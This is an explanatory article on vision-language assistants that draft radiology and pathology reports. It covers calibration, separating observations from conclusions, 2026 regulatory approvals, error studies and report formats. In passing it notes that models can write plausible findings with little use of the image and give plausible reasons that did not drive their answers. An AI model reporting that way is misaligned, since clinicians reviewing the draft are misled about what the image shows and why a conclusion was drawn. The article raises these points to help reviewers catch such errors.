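# Separating observation from inference in radiology and pathology reports drafted by vision-language assistants

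## What an imaging assistant writes and what a clinical report contains

A vision-language assistant is a model that takes images and text as input and writes text. In radiology and pathology, it usually drafts the clinical report, in which a specialist describes an imaging exam or tissue specimen and explains to the treating clinician what it probably means. It can also answer questions about the image. A radiologist or pathologist is supposed to review, correct and sign the draft report.

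Radiology and pathology reports mix observations and inferences. "Opacity in the right lower lung" describes a pale area that a trained reader can point to on the image. "Pneumonia" is a judgment about why the area is pale, based on medical knowledge and often on the patient's symptoms. The observation can be wrong, because the pale area may be a skin fold. Even if the opacity is real, the cause may be collapsed lung or a tumour instead of pneumonia. Radiologists check an observation by looking at the image again and an inference by reconsidering the patient's case, so a draft that states both with the same confidence doesn't help them decide which to do.

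### From pixels to sentences

A digital radiograph is a grid of brightness values, usually several million of them. The assistant's first component, the image encoder, takes a smaller copy of the image and cuts it into squares. With squares 14 pixels on a side, an image of 448 by 448 pixels yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares. The encoder turns each square into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and then adjusts each vector using the others over many layers. The numbers for a square at the base of the right lung therefore also reflect the diaphragm beneath it and the appearance of the opposite lung. A pattern across many numbers, rather than any single number, usually represents a finding such as an opacity.

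A second, smaller component converts these vectors into the format in which the language model represents words. The language model then receives one long sequence, made up of the image vectors and the prompt. The prompt holds an instruction and whatever else the developer passes along, such as the patient's age, the reason for the exam or an earlier report. From this sequence the model computes a probability for every word (strictly, every word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. It selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the draft is complete. For an image *I*, a prompt *P* and a report of *T* words:

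$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid I,P)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid I,\,P,\,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

So each next word depends on the image, the prompt, the words already on the page and the function *p* itself. Training on past reports has shaped *p*, which is how the model acquires its language habits. The Korean company DeepNoid trained its drafting product M4CXR on more than 10 million chest radiographs and their reports, according to 조 (2026), in *촤우식 딥노이드 "의료 AI 선도기업 될 것"…M4CXR 상용화가 출발점*. In such training, the developer usually gives the model a radiograph and the radiologist's report on it, then adjusts the model so that the radiologist's words become more probable. But a radiologist who wrote "pneumonia" may have known about a fever, a blood count or last week's radiograph, and training makes the word more probable whether or not the image supported it.

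Suppose that after the words "right lower lung opacity, likely" a model assigns "pneumonia" a probability of 0.70 and "atelectasis" (collapse of lung tissue) 0.15. The 0.70 is the model's estimate of how likely that word is to come next in text of this kind, not the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Removing "fever and cough" from the prompt might lower it to 0.45, even though the image is unchanged. Similarly, a model can assign a high probability to "no pneumothorax", meaning no air between the lung and the chest wall, because radiologists write the phrase in so many reports. Researchers have documented models that write plausible findings with little use of the image.

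Products differ in their inputs. Harrison.ai says in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its drafting software analyses the current image together with relevant earlier images, the clinical history and earlier reports. HOPPR's Presto takes findings from other AI models that the radiology practice has chosen and places them in each radiologist's own template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). If those models miss a nodule, Presto cannot include it in the draft. If a system receives a single image and no earlier report, the phrase "new since the prior study" can only be habitual wording, because the system has nothing to compare the image with.

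### The parts of a report

Long before AI, radiologists partly separated observation from inference by dividing their reports into sections. RadiologyInfo.org's patient guide, *All About Your Radiology Report*, describes the usual ones. The type of exam comes first, followed by the history or reason for the exam, also called the indication. The guide's example is a 64-year-old woman with a history of breast cancer and new abdominal pain. The comparison section lists any earlier exams the radiologist consulted, and the technique section records how the staff performed this one. In the findings section, the radiologist goes through the body area by area and records what is normal, abnormal or possibly abnormal. The impression at the end summarizes the most important findings, offers possible causes (the differential diagnosis) and may recommend a further test. The guide calls the impression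 the most important part of the report for the patient and the doctor.

In principle, the findings section records what the radiologist saw and the impression gives the interpretation. Practice is looser, even in a teaching example. The guide's sample findings for an abdominal CT include "probable hepatic steatosis", or fatty liver, which is a diagnosis. The radiologist sees a liver that looks darker than it should, but the sample never mentions this. The kidney entry is better because it describes small dark lesions "too small to characterize" before adding that they likely reflect benign cysts. The impression mentions the fatty liver again but changes "probable" to "suggestive of". The radiologist probably didn't become less sure between the two sections, but the wording leaves that possibility open. A model that learns from reports like this one also learns to mix observation with inference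 and to express certainty inconsistently.

A pathology report usually identifies the patient and the specimen, gives the clinical history, and describes the tissue as it looks to the naked eye (the gross description) and, in many reports, under the microscope. It also gives the diagnosis, often near the top, and the results of any special stains or molecular tests. Some reports include a comment that explains the reasoning behind the diagnosis.

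### An invented case and the terms it needs

One invented case serves as the running example. A 68-year-old has a fever and a cough, and a clinician orders a chest radiograph. The assistant produces this draft:

> Patchy right lower lung opacity. Consolidation, new since the prior study. Pneumonia. No pneumothorax.

An *observation* is a statement about what is visible in the image, such as "patchy right lower lung opacity." A reader could point to it without knowing the patient's history. A *conclusion*, such as "pneumonia," is inferred from observations together with medical knowledge or clinical context. A *context statement* depends on evidence outside the current image, in the history, a laboratory result or an earlier exam. "New since the prior study" is a context statement because it requires comparison with an earlier exam. The other two phrases are harder to place. "Consolidation"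 means that something such as fluid or pus has replaced the air in part of the lung. Radiologists recognize it by its appearance, but using the word also involves a judgment about the tissue. "No pneumothorax" reports an absence, which a reader can't point to in quite the same way as an opacity.

Doubt also comes in two kinds. *Detection uncertainty* is doubt about whether a feature is there, such as whether a faint patch is real or just overlapping soft tissue. *Interpretation uncertainty* is doubt about what a feature means, given that it is there. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers the stated certainty of a claim, such as "possible" or "suspicious for", and its position determines which doubt it expresses. "Possible right lower lung opacity" expresses doubt about whether the opacity is there, while "Right lower lung opacity, possibly pneumonia" expresses doubt only about its cause.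 "Possible right lower lung pneumonia" could mean either, so the clinician cannot tell whether a second radiograph or a blood test would resolve the doubt.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often statements made with that confidence are correct. If an assistant attaches 0.9 to a hundred statements, about ninety of them should be true. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the statements into groups by stated confidence. For each group take the gap between the average confidence and the share that turned out correct, ignoring the sign. Then average the gaps, giving each group weight according to its size:

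$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{correct}_g-\mathrm{confidence}_g\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of statements in group *g* and *N* is the total. Suppose an assistant makes ten statements with 0.9 confidence and ten with 0.6 confidence, and six in each group are correct. The gap is 0.3 for the first group and 0 for the second. Each group holds half the statements, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

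An assistant can get a perfect ECE of zero without distinguishing its correct statements from its incorrect ones. If this one had assigned a confidence of 0.6 to all twenty statements, twelve of which were correct, its ECE would be zero, but a radiologist could not use those confidence values to decide which statements to check first.

Pooling observations with conclusions causes a different problem, because opposite calibration errors can cancel out. Suppose an assistant makes ten observations and ten conclusions, all with 0.8 confidence, and all ten observations but only six conclusions are correct. Sixteen of the twenty statements are correct, which matches the stated confidence, so the pooled ECE is again zero. But the observations are underconfident by 0.2 and the conclusions are overconfident by 0.2. A developer who checks only the pooled ECE would not see that the assistant overstates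 its diagnoses.

### Report-drafting products in late 2026

These questions became practical in 2026, when drafting products reached regulators. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far given these products Breakthrough Device Designation. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency during development and priority in review, but it does not permit the company to market the device. To be marketed, most imaging software needs a 510(k) clearance, the FDA's finding that a device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market.

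Cognita Chest X-Ray was reportedly the first generative model in radiology to receive the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation (Hall, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, March 2026). Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest radiographs and writes preliminary report text, followed in June (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). It is intended to cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced its designation in late November. The company describes its device as investigational and not FDA-cleared, and says that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization.

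DeepHealth obtained a 510(k) clearance in September for software that detects and localizes suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs. The software covers nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the mediastinum and hila (the central chest and the roots of the lungs), and abnormalities of the pleural space around the lungs, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The clearance does not cover drafting reports. DeepHealth sells a separate product, Reporting Pro, which combines speech recognition with AI-generated findings and impressions, according to Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026). As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have cleared any generative model that drafts radiology reports from images.

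South Korea has gone further. In June its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved M4CXR as a Class 3 medical device that drafts preliminary chest radiograph reports covering 41 types of finding (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*). By the end of August DeepNoid had contracts to supply Pusan National and Hwasun Chonnam National university hospitals (Money Today, 2026, *DeepNoid supplies chest X-ray AI 'M4CXR' to Hwasun Chonnam National University Hospital*). The approval rested on a retrospective trial at several hospitals, which compared the rate of incorrect diagnoses in M4CXR's drafts with the rate in radiologists' reports and found the drafts no worse. It was reasonable to test the drafts' conclusions this way, but a draft that reached the right diagnosis through a wrong description of the image could presumably pass.

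Most of the other published figures concern speed and missed findings. Harrison.ai reports a 49% cut in reporting time in a pilot study. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, five radiologists who read 758 chest radiographs with a Korean model, AIRead, saved an average of 14 seconds per image and detected certain findings more often. The Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology's position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, however, describes the accuracy, reliability and clinical utility of AI drafting systems as uncertain. It draws on a survey of twenty thoracic radiologists who had reviewed 60 cases with a drafting tool.

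The FDA wrote in a discussion paper that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, and it is considering benchmarks as part of premarket review, according to MedTech Dive's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI*. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the agency has also given Cognita a $1.29 million research contract to build a "jury" of several language models that grades both human and AI-written reports across about a million exams. The 18-month contract took effect on June 22, 2026, so Cognita is now developing a way to grade the kind of product it hopes to sell. The jury builds on GREEN, an earlier method that looks for clinically meaningful differences between a generated report and a clinician's reference report. If the reference report lists "probable hepatic steatosis"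 among its findings, there is no obvious reason for such a comparison to mark the same phrase in a draft as misplaced.

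## Sorting statements into observations, conclusions and information from outside the image

A reviewer needs a rule for classifying statements before marking "probable hepatic steatosis" as misplaced in a list of findings. The definitions of observation, conclusion and context statement are enough to classify "opacity" and "pneumonia", but reviewers could still disagree about "consolidation" and "no pneumothorax", and such terms are common in reports.

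In one workable procedure, the reviewer first splits each sentence into single claims, because a sentence such as "Consolidation, new since the prior study" contains two. The reviewer then places each claim on a scale that runs from what the image shows to why the patient is ill, applies three tests to it, and writes down what supports it.

### From a whiter area to its cause

| Step | Example | What a reader needs in order to write it |
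|---|---|---|
| Raw feature | A whiter area low in the right lung | The image |
| Named sign | Consolidation | The image, and training in how airless lung looks |
| Disease | Pneumonia | The sign, knowledge of what produces it, and usually the patient's symptoms |
| Cause | Aspiration (inhaling food, fluid or stomach contents) | The disease, and evidence of how it started, such as trouble swallowing |

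The steps show how much a claim depends on information besides the image, not how certain it is. A radiologist may be surer of pneumonia in a feverish patient with one densely white lobe than of a faint shadow in another patient's lung.

For chest imaging, *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, 2024) already does much of this sorting by labeling some terms "descriptors" to separate them from terms that imply a diagnosis. Members of the Fleischner Society, a group of chest imaging specialists, offer the definitions as a consensus proposal, not as strict rules. "Opacity" is a descriptor for any nonspecific area that blocks more of the X-ray beam and so looks whiter. "Consolidation" is also a descriptor, while "pneumonia" is a diagnostic term for infection of the lung tissue.

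Some words that sound like descriptions also state conclusions. "Honeycombing" suggests a cluster of small cysts but also implies substantial scarring, and Bankier restricts it to scans with other signs of scarring. "Bronchiectasis" means irreversible widening of the airways. One image can show that an airway is wide but not that it will stay wide, so the glossary's recommended term is "bronchial dilatation" until someone has established that the condition is chronic. An assistant could make the same substitution without omitting anything visible in the image.

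### Measurements, comparisons and negatives

A measurement usually comes with a category. In the glossary, a round opacity of up to 30 mm is a nodule and anything larger is a mass. A nodule below 6 mm is a micronodule; the society raised this limit from 3 mm to fit current guidelines on which nodules need follow-up. If one reader measures an opacity at 29 mm and another at 31 mm, the first will call it a nodule and the second a mass, although nothing in the patient differs. The categories are less consistent for lymph nodes, because radiologists use either 10 or 15 mm as the upper limit of normal, and Bankier calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary. "A 12 mm lymph node" is an observation, but calling the node "enlarged" also depends on which limit the writer used, so the draft should give the number and, if it uses the category, the limit.

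A comparison such as "the opacity is new since the prior study" contains at least three claims: the opacity is present now, it was absent before, and the earlier image would have shown it. The third claim can easily be false, for example when the earlier radiograph cut off the lung base. The reviewer should classify the present opacity as an observation and the change as a context statement, supported by the date of the earlier exam.

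Negative statements also need to be broken into parts. "No pneumothorax" implies that someone or something searched for air around the lung, that the image could have shown it, and that none was found. On an upright radiograph, readers look for a thin curved line where the lung surface has come away from the chest wall. Bankier warns that a pneumothorax may be difficult to detect when the patient is lying down, so the same statement is weaker evidence in that case. Human searches are also incomplete. According to Waite, Farooq and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, radiologists searching for nodules on chest CT point their sharp central vision at only about 27% to 69% of the lung. An image encoder processes every square, but that doesn't mean it has checked each one for a pneumothorax.

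Negative statements also range from observation to conclusion. "No visible pleural line" reports the absence of a raw image feature, whereas "no pneumonia" rules out a disease. Changing "no opacity" to "no pneumonia" in a draft adds a conclusion, because a patient with early pneumonia can have a normal radiograph.

### Three tests

*The pointing test.* Can a reader mark the place on the image? For a negative, the reader marks the region searched.

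*The agreement test.* Would trained readers who see the image without the history agree on the statement?

*The history test.* Keep the image fixed and change only the history. Should the statement change?

The agreement test measures how reliable a statement is more than whether it is an observation or a conclusion. Readers may all recognize a disease at a glance and still differ over plain descriptions. According to the glossary, radiologists are inconsistent, with one another and with themselves, when they call a nodule solid, part-solid or ground-glass (hazy enough to leave the vessels visible). Requiring full agreement would also be too strict. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, describes a study in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. They had major disagreements with a colleague's earlier report in 26% of cases and with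 their own in 32%.

The history test is the most useful of the three, but the word "should" needs some care because history does change what radiologists report. Brady cites an experiment by Tudor and colleagues in which five experienced radiologists read a set of normal and abnormal radiographs without clinical information, then read them again with it five months later. Mean accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Some of the gain may have come from looking harder in the right place, which is a good use of the history.

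There is a further complication when a feature is faint. Suppose that 10% of all patients having a chest radiograph have a real opacity in the right lower lung, but 40% of those with a fever and a cough do. Suppose too that a certain faint patch is four times as likely to appear when there is a real opacity as when there isn't. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{odds after seeing the patch}=\text{odds before}\times 4$$

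Without the history, the odds that the opacity exists go from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. With it, they go from 2:3 to 8:3, or 73%. The history can legitimately change how confident a reader is that the opacity exists, but the assistant should still report what the image alone supports, because the clinician already knows about the fever. A clinician who mistakes the 73% for an image-only figure and adjusts for the symptoms again will arrive at 94%.

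Here is the invented case, with the answers one would expect from trained readers:

| Claim | Can a reader point to it? | Would readers agree without the history? | Should it change with the history alone? | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy right lower lung opacity | Yes | Mostly | No | Observation (raw feature) |
| Consolidation | Yes | Less often | No | Observation (named sign) |
| New since the prior study | Only with both images | Yes, given both images | No | Context statement |
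| Pneumonia | To the opacity, not to the infection | Quite possibly | Yes | Conclusion (disease) |
| No pneumothorax | Only to the region searched | Usually, on an upright image | No | Observation (negative) |

The tests give the same result for the opacity and, to some extent, different results for everything else. "Pneumonia" might pass the agreement test, since many readers would guess it from the image, but it fails the history test. If the patient had no fever and had just had abdominal surgery, collapsed lung would become a much stronger candidate, even though the image was the same. "New since the prior study" passes the history test but isn't an observation, because nobody can make the claim from the current image. "Consolidation" is the hardest to classify. A fever shouldn't change whether the lung looks consolidated, but it probably does make readers more likely to use the word.

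The order of the tests matters when they conflict. The reviewer first asks whether the claim reports information from outside the current image or compares the image with such information. If so, it is a context statement. If not, the reviewer uses the history test to decide whether it is an observation or a conclusion. For an observation, the pointing test then shows where to check it, and the agreement test roughly indicates how firmly to word it.

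Small changes of wording can change which category a statement belongs to. "Right lower lung" describes a position on the image, but "right lower lobe" is a claim about anatomy, and the middle and lower lobes overlap on a frontal radiograph. According to the glossary, readers identify segments, the smaller divisions of a lobe, "inferentially", from the airway and artery that supply them. "Pneumothorax" can be an observation, but a definitive diagnosis of "tension pneumothorax", in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest, needs clinical or physiological evidence.

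### Is there a line to draw?

A philosopher of perception might object that even "opacity" is an interpretation. *Perceptual Learning* (Jenkin, 2023) begins with a radiologist who sees a cancer in an X-ray where the patient sees a muddle of grey and white. According to Jenkin, repeated experience has changed the radiologist's perception as well as their beliefs. Radiologists learn to tell apart shades that look identical to other people and to see a tumour as a single unit.

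This trained perception is fast. In an experiment described in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Kundel and Nodine showed experienced radiologists X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly for a deliberate search, and the radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities. Trained perception also depends on knowledge. Waite and colleagues describe a 17-year-old's knee radiograph with a dent in the end of the thigh bone, a sign of a torn ligament. Several radiologists missed the dent even though they had unlimited time and knew that the film was abnormal. Waite and colleagues suspect that people who don't know the sign won't notice it. Stokes (2023) argues in *Précis of Thinking and Perceiving* that such experts have perceptual advantages that depend on what they have learned about their field.

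The word "consolidation" adds to the difficulty because it already involves a judgment about the tissue. A reader sees uniform whitening on a radiograph and infers that some material has replaced the air. Bankier can still label the word a descriptor because it doesn't specify what that material is or why it is there.

I think these points rule out any scheme that treats observation and inference as completely separate categories. They are a much weaker objection to the history test because, as Jenkin explains, perceptual learning happens slowly, over years of practice. Whether a person's current beliefs can change what they see now is a separate and far more disputed question. A radiologist brings the same training to every patient, but the fever is specific to one of them. The history test concerns only the fever, so it can separate claims even if training shapes everything an expert sees.

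There is also evidence that the two skills develop separately. Dutch radiology residents sit a national test twice a year, and Waite and colleagues report that for the first three years their scores on image questions rose faster than their scores on factual ones. In an experiment, people with no knowledge of radiographs trained on 1,280 hip images for 52 minutes, and the best of them then detected fractures about as accurately as board-certified radiologists. They plainly weren't reasoning from medical knowledge. But the result also suggests that observation can't always be separated from diagnosis, because the fractures they learned to see are themselves diagnoses.

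A graded scale can accommodate such cases. Landers (2021), in *Specialized Visual Experiences*, argues that experts see learned overall patterns, which stay recognizable when the details vary. Landers also raises the possibility of a spectrum from simple properties such as shape and colour, through these patterns, to kinds of thing. Consolidation fits the middle of that spectrum well, because a radiologist can see the pattern without seeing that fluid has replaced air.

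The scale is useful only if each step comes with its support. For the invented case, that would look like this:

- Opacity: a whiter area in the right lower lung on the current image.
- Consolidation: the opacity, plus uniform whitening within the patches. The draft mentions only "patchy", so a reviewer has to check.
- Pneumonia: the consolidation, plus fever and cough.
- Aspiration: no support in the image or the history, so the draft is right to leave it out.

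When a draft lists the support for each conclusion, a radiologist who rejects "consolidation" can see that "pneumonia" has lost part of its support, without first deciding whether consolidation is an observation. The listed support also needs checking, because a language model can write a plausible reason that didn't influence its answer.

### The American College of Radiology's rule for nonphysicians

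Radiologists already have to make a similar distinction when they decide who may write what. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, reserves interpretation for physicians, including those in training. It defines an interpretation by its content and "the nature of intellectual activity which produced it", regardless of where it appears in the report or how complete it is. Text in the findings section can therefore be an interpretation, as can a draft that only a radiologist will read.

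Nonphysicians may supply observations in limited circumstances. A sonographer who acquired ultrasound images may give the radiologist a draft worksheet of what they observed during the scan. Someone who performed or assisted in an invasive procedure may describe it in any part of the report. But the College considers it inappropriate for nonphysicians to routinely provide observations on radiographs or CT scans they did not help acquire. The rule depends on the person's role as well as the content, so a technologist who wrote only "right lower lung opacity" could break it.

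These provisions concern people, and the College describes the document as an educational tool, not a legal standard. The content test, if applied to software by analogy, would make "pneumonia" an interpretation wherever it appears in an assistant's draft, even if the output is called preliminary. The College offers no test for borderline words such as "consolidation", so it doesn't settle the dispute about where observation ends.

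### How radiologists' errors divide

Research on radiologists' mistakes suggests that observing and concluding fail separately, as they should if they are separate steps. A radiologist makes a perceptual error by not reporting a visible abnormality, and an interpretive (or cognitive) error by finding the abnormality but misjudging what it means. Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total, and Waite and colleagues put them at 42–80%.

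For *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019) collected 254 errors over 19 months at one academic centre, mostly on CT and MRI. A neuroradiology fellow and two staff neuroradiologists reviewed each case, with access to later clinical information, and by consensus classified 190 errors (74.8%) as perceptual and 64 (25.2%) as interpretive.

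Radiologists who made perceptual errors were reading faster than those who made interpretive errors, at 6.0 cases an hour against 5.0, and were further into their shifts. Interpretive errors made up 52% of the errors in infectious, inflammatory and autoimmune disease but under 30% in every other category. They also made up a larger share of errors on MRI than on CT. Patel and colleagues had no comparison group of correctly read cases, so their figures describe the mix of errors and not the risk of making one.

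In a larger series, described in *Errors in Radiology*, the radiologists Kim and Mansfield classified 1,269 errors from 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses. In Brady's breakdown, 42% were visible abnormalities that went unreported, 22% were abnormalities missed after the radiologist had found a first one, and only 9% came from faulty reasoning. Another 13% involved information from outside the image, a category hidden by the two-way split between observations and conclusions, so statements that rely on such information evidently need their own checks. Of all the errors, 6% came from relying uncritically on an earlier report, 5% from not consulting earlier images and 2% from a wrong or incomplete history.

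All these shares depend on reviewers working backwards from a report. Reviewers who know the outcome tend to overrate how visible an abnormality was, and an omission in the report doesn't prove that the radiologist never looked at the lesion. Waite and colleagues report that in eye-tracking studies of chest radiographs, bone radiographs and mammograms, about 40% of omissions were decision errors, in which the reader's gaze rested on the lesion for longer than half a second to a second but the reader failed to recognize it or dismissed it. If the same proportion held for the 190 perceptual errors in the neuroradiology series, 76 of them would be reclassified as cognitive, leaving 114 perceptual errors and 140 cognitive ones. This is only an illustration, because nobody tracked those radiologists' eyes, but it shows how uncertain the usual three-to-one ratio is. There is much better evidence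 that the steps can fail separately than there is on how often each one fails.

Models also show both kinds of failure. In one case from *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 missed a ballooned lower ureter that radiologists could see clearly, and confidently reported multiple cysts instead. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists classified 100 wrong answers from models on neurological cases. They attributed 51% to faulty reasoning from correctly observed features, 27% to perceptual failure, 13% to invented findings and 9% to gaps in knowledge. This looks like the reverse of the pattern in radiologists, but the comparison is weak because the neurologists were marking benchmark answers rather than mistakes from clinical practice, and because a model that names the right feature hasn't necessarily found it in the image.

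The classification matters in practice because different kinds of error need different remedies. *MedEvo* (2026) pairs each type of model error with a corrective step. The model inspects the relevant region again if it missed a finding, realigns the images if it matched a finding to the wrong place on another image, and reasons again with the omitted evidence if it left evidence out of its reasoning. In the invented case, if the draft didn't account for a recent operation, another look at the image would just confirm the opacity and leave the conclusion of "pneumonia" unchanged.

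## Placing observations and conclusions in a radiology report

After a reviewer sorts the claims in a draft, each claim needs a place in the report. Two professional bodies offer guidance on where to put it. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) sets a baseline for people of any profession who report imaging. An American College of Radiology document reserves interpretation for physicians and suggests a report format. Both bodies write mainly for people, so a developer has to turn their rules into instructions an assistant can follow.

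| Part of the report | Royal College of Radiologists | American College of Radiology | Instruction for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical details | Include them, preferably in the referrer's own words | Include relevant clinical information | Copy the referral text and keep it out of the findings |
| Earlier exams | Say so if a relevant exam is unavailable and this may affect the interpretation | Compare with earlier exams when appropriate and available | Give the date of each earlier exam received; without one, never write "new" or "unchanged" |
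| Findings | State the relevant findings, with room for incidental ones | Use anatomic, pathologic and radiologic terms | Describe what the image shows and move disease names to the conclusion |
| Negatives | Leave out lists of irrelevant ones | No specific rule | Report a negative only if it is relevant and the system checked for it |
| Limitations | State them factually in the conclusion | State them in the body of the report | Name the limitation and the claim that it weakens |
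| Conclusion | Answer the clinical question briefly; explain uncertainty or rank the possible diagnoses | Give a specific diagnosis when possible and a differential when appropriate | Answer the question, rank the alternatives and say what would change the ranking |
| AI content | Identify it; a named human author must verify and approve it | Allows computer-generated templates | Mark the draft and block its release until a named radiologist approves it |

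The last column is stricter than either standard about what belongs in the findings. Neither body bars diagnoses from that section, and the American format expects some pathologic terms there, so a radiologist who lists "probable hepatic steatosis" as a finding breaks no rule. A colleague can ask that radiologist what the liver looked like, but an assistant asked the same question might give a plausible description that has little basis in the image. Its draft should therefore include the description from the start.

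The American format puts the answer to the clinical question in the body of the report, while the British format puts it in the conclusion. The British placement suits an assistant better, because the answer to a question such as "Is this pneumonia?" is a conclusion.

Both bodies let short reports omit a conclusion, and the Royal College gives radiographs as an example. But if an assistant drafts a chest radiograph report without a conclusion section, it has to put inferences such as "pneumonia" among the findings. The assistant should therefore write a conclusion for any abnormal radiograph, even if it is only one line long.

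The Royal College also wants the conclusion to explain which non-imaging results could change the interpretation, and how. It warns against blanket phrases such as "clinical correlation advised". That phrase is probably common in the past reports used to train a model, so developers may have to train the model to avoid it.

### Formats that imply a check

Under the British standards, a structured or AI-generated format should not imply "a degree of scrutiny that has not taken place". Suppose a chest template has ten headings. The assistant detects an opacity, describes it under "lungs" and fills in the other nine headings with "normal". If the developer has tested the assistant on only six of those nine, the other three lines imply a check that may not have happened. A safer default is a blank line or "not assessed", which a radiologist can replace after examining the image.

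The rule also applies to the radiologist. Ten lines of findings above a signature suggest that someone examined ten areas, even if the radiologist looked only at the one the assistant flagged.

AI content is harder to identify once the radiologist edits the draft. A radiologist might keep the assistant's findings, rewrite its impression and add a sentence about a rib. The reader then can't tell who wrote what from a note at the top saying "drafted with AI". The Royal College doesn't say how detailed the marking of AI content should be. Reporting software could record the origin of each sentence and display it on request, which would keep the report readable and still let an investigator trace an error.

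### BI-RADS, from description to category

Breast imaging has a much stricter system, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which combines a fixed vocabulary, a standard report order and numbered assessment categories. *RADS ALPHABET*, a guide for young and general radiologists, dates the initial development of BI-RADS to 1986 and calls it the first published system of its type. The American College of Radiology (2025) released the current version in December 2025.

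On the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), the radiologist describes the lesion before assessing it. For a mass, this means choosing one of four shapes, one of four margins and one of four densities, which gives 64 possible descriptions. A mass might be irregular in shape, spiculated (with lines radiating from it) and high in density. The radiologist then selects one assessment category, and each category comes with a next step:

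| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Incomplete | Not applicable | More imaging, or comparison with earlier exams |
| 1: Negative; 2: Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3: Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months or continued surveillance |
| 4A: Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 4B: Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Tissue diagnosis |
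| 4C: High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Tissue diagnosis |
| 5: Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Tissue diagnosis |
| 6: Cancer already proven by biopsy | Not applicable | Clinical follow-up and treatment |

The radiologist still has to judge which category fits the description, because the form has no formula for this. But a second radiologist can see both the description and the category and dispute either one. They might accept the description but prefer category 4C to 5, or object that the margin is indistinct rather than spiculated.

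The latest revision moved the descriptions closer to pure observation. According to the list of changes in the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025), the College replaced "milk of calcium" with "layering" to describe how the calcium looks rather than what the sediment consists of. It merged "dystrophic" calcifications into "coarse" ones for a similar reason. It also dropped "developing asymmetry", which included a context statement in an observation, so that no descriptor includes a change over time. Comparison with earlier exams now comes near the start of the report, before the findings.

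Some inference remains in the description. The form sorts calcifications under the headings "typically benign" and "suspicious morphology", so a radiologist who picks a descriptor has already made part of the assessment. This is deliberate, since the College developed descriptors that correlate reliably with benign or malignant disease, as *Histopathological Analysis of Vacuum-Assisted Breast Biopsy in Relation to Microcalcification Findings* explains. The descriptions therefore depend on a theory of cancer, but BI-RADS records them separately from the assessment.

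The percentages also let a practice audit its assessments. If it puts 500 patients in category 3, at most about 10 should have cancer. If 25 do, the rate is 5%, which falls in the range for category 4A, and those patients should have had a biopsy instead of a six-month wait. This is a calibration check that uses ranges instead of single probabilities. Radiologists need such checks too. The breast radiologist Destounis told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that many find their category 3 "running 20 percent or 30 percent". The figure could mean the cancer rate or the share of patients in the category, but Destounis recommends an audit either way.

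An assistant for chest radiographs can borrow only part of BI-RADS. It can use a closed vocabulary, such as the Fleischner Society's descriptors, and describe findings before drawing conclusions. It can also borrow category 0, "incomplete". An assistant that has no earlier image should be able to request one instead of guessing whether an opacity is new. The percentages are harder to copy because they give the likelihood of one disease, breast cancer, and a biopsy usually shows whether the radiologist was right. By contrast, a patient with a fever and an opacity could have any of several diseases, and often no single test can determine which.

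### Three layouts for the same claims

Neither college prescribes a way to show which findings support a conclusion. There are three obvious layouts, and the arguments for each are based on how people use reports, not on a trial comparing them.

| Layout | How the invented case would look |
|---|---|
| Separate sections | Findings: Patchy right lower lung opacity. Impression: Probably pneumonia. |
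| A label on each sentence | Observation: Patchy right lower lung opacity. Conclusion: Probably pneumonia. |
| Numbered links | Findings: 1. Patchy right lower lung opacity. Impression: Probably pneumonia (1; fever and cough). |

Separate sections are familiar. Referrers know where to look, existing reporting software already has the fields, and both colleges' guidance fits the layout. The weakness is that editing one section doesn't update the other. If a radiologist looks again, decides that the opacity is a skin fold, and deletes it from the findings, they must also remember to change "probably pneumonia" in the impression. This is simple with one finding, but with twelve findings and four conclusions, a contradiction could easily reach the signed report.

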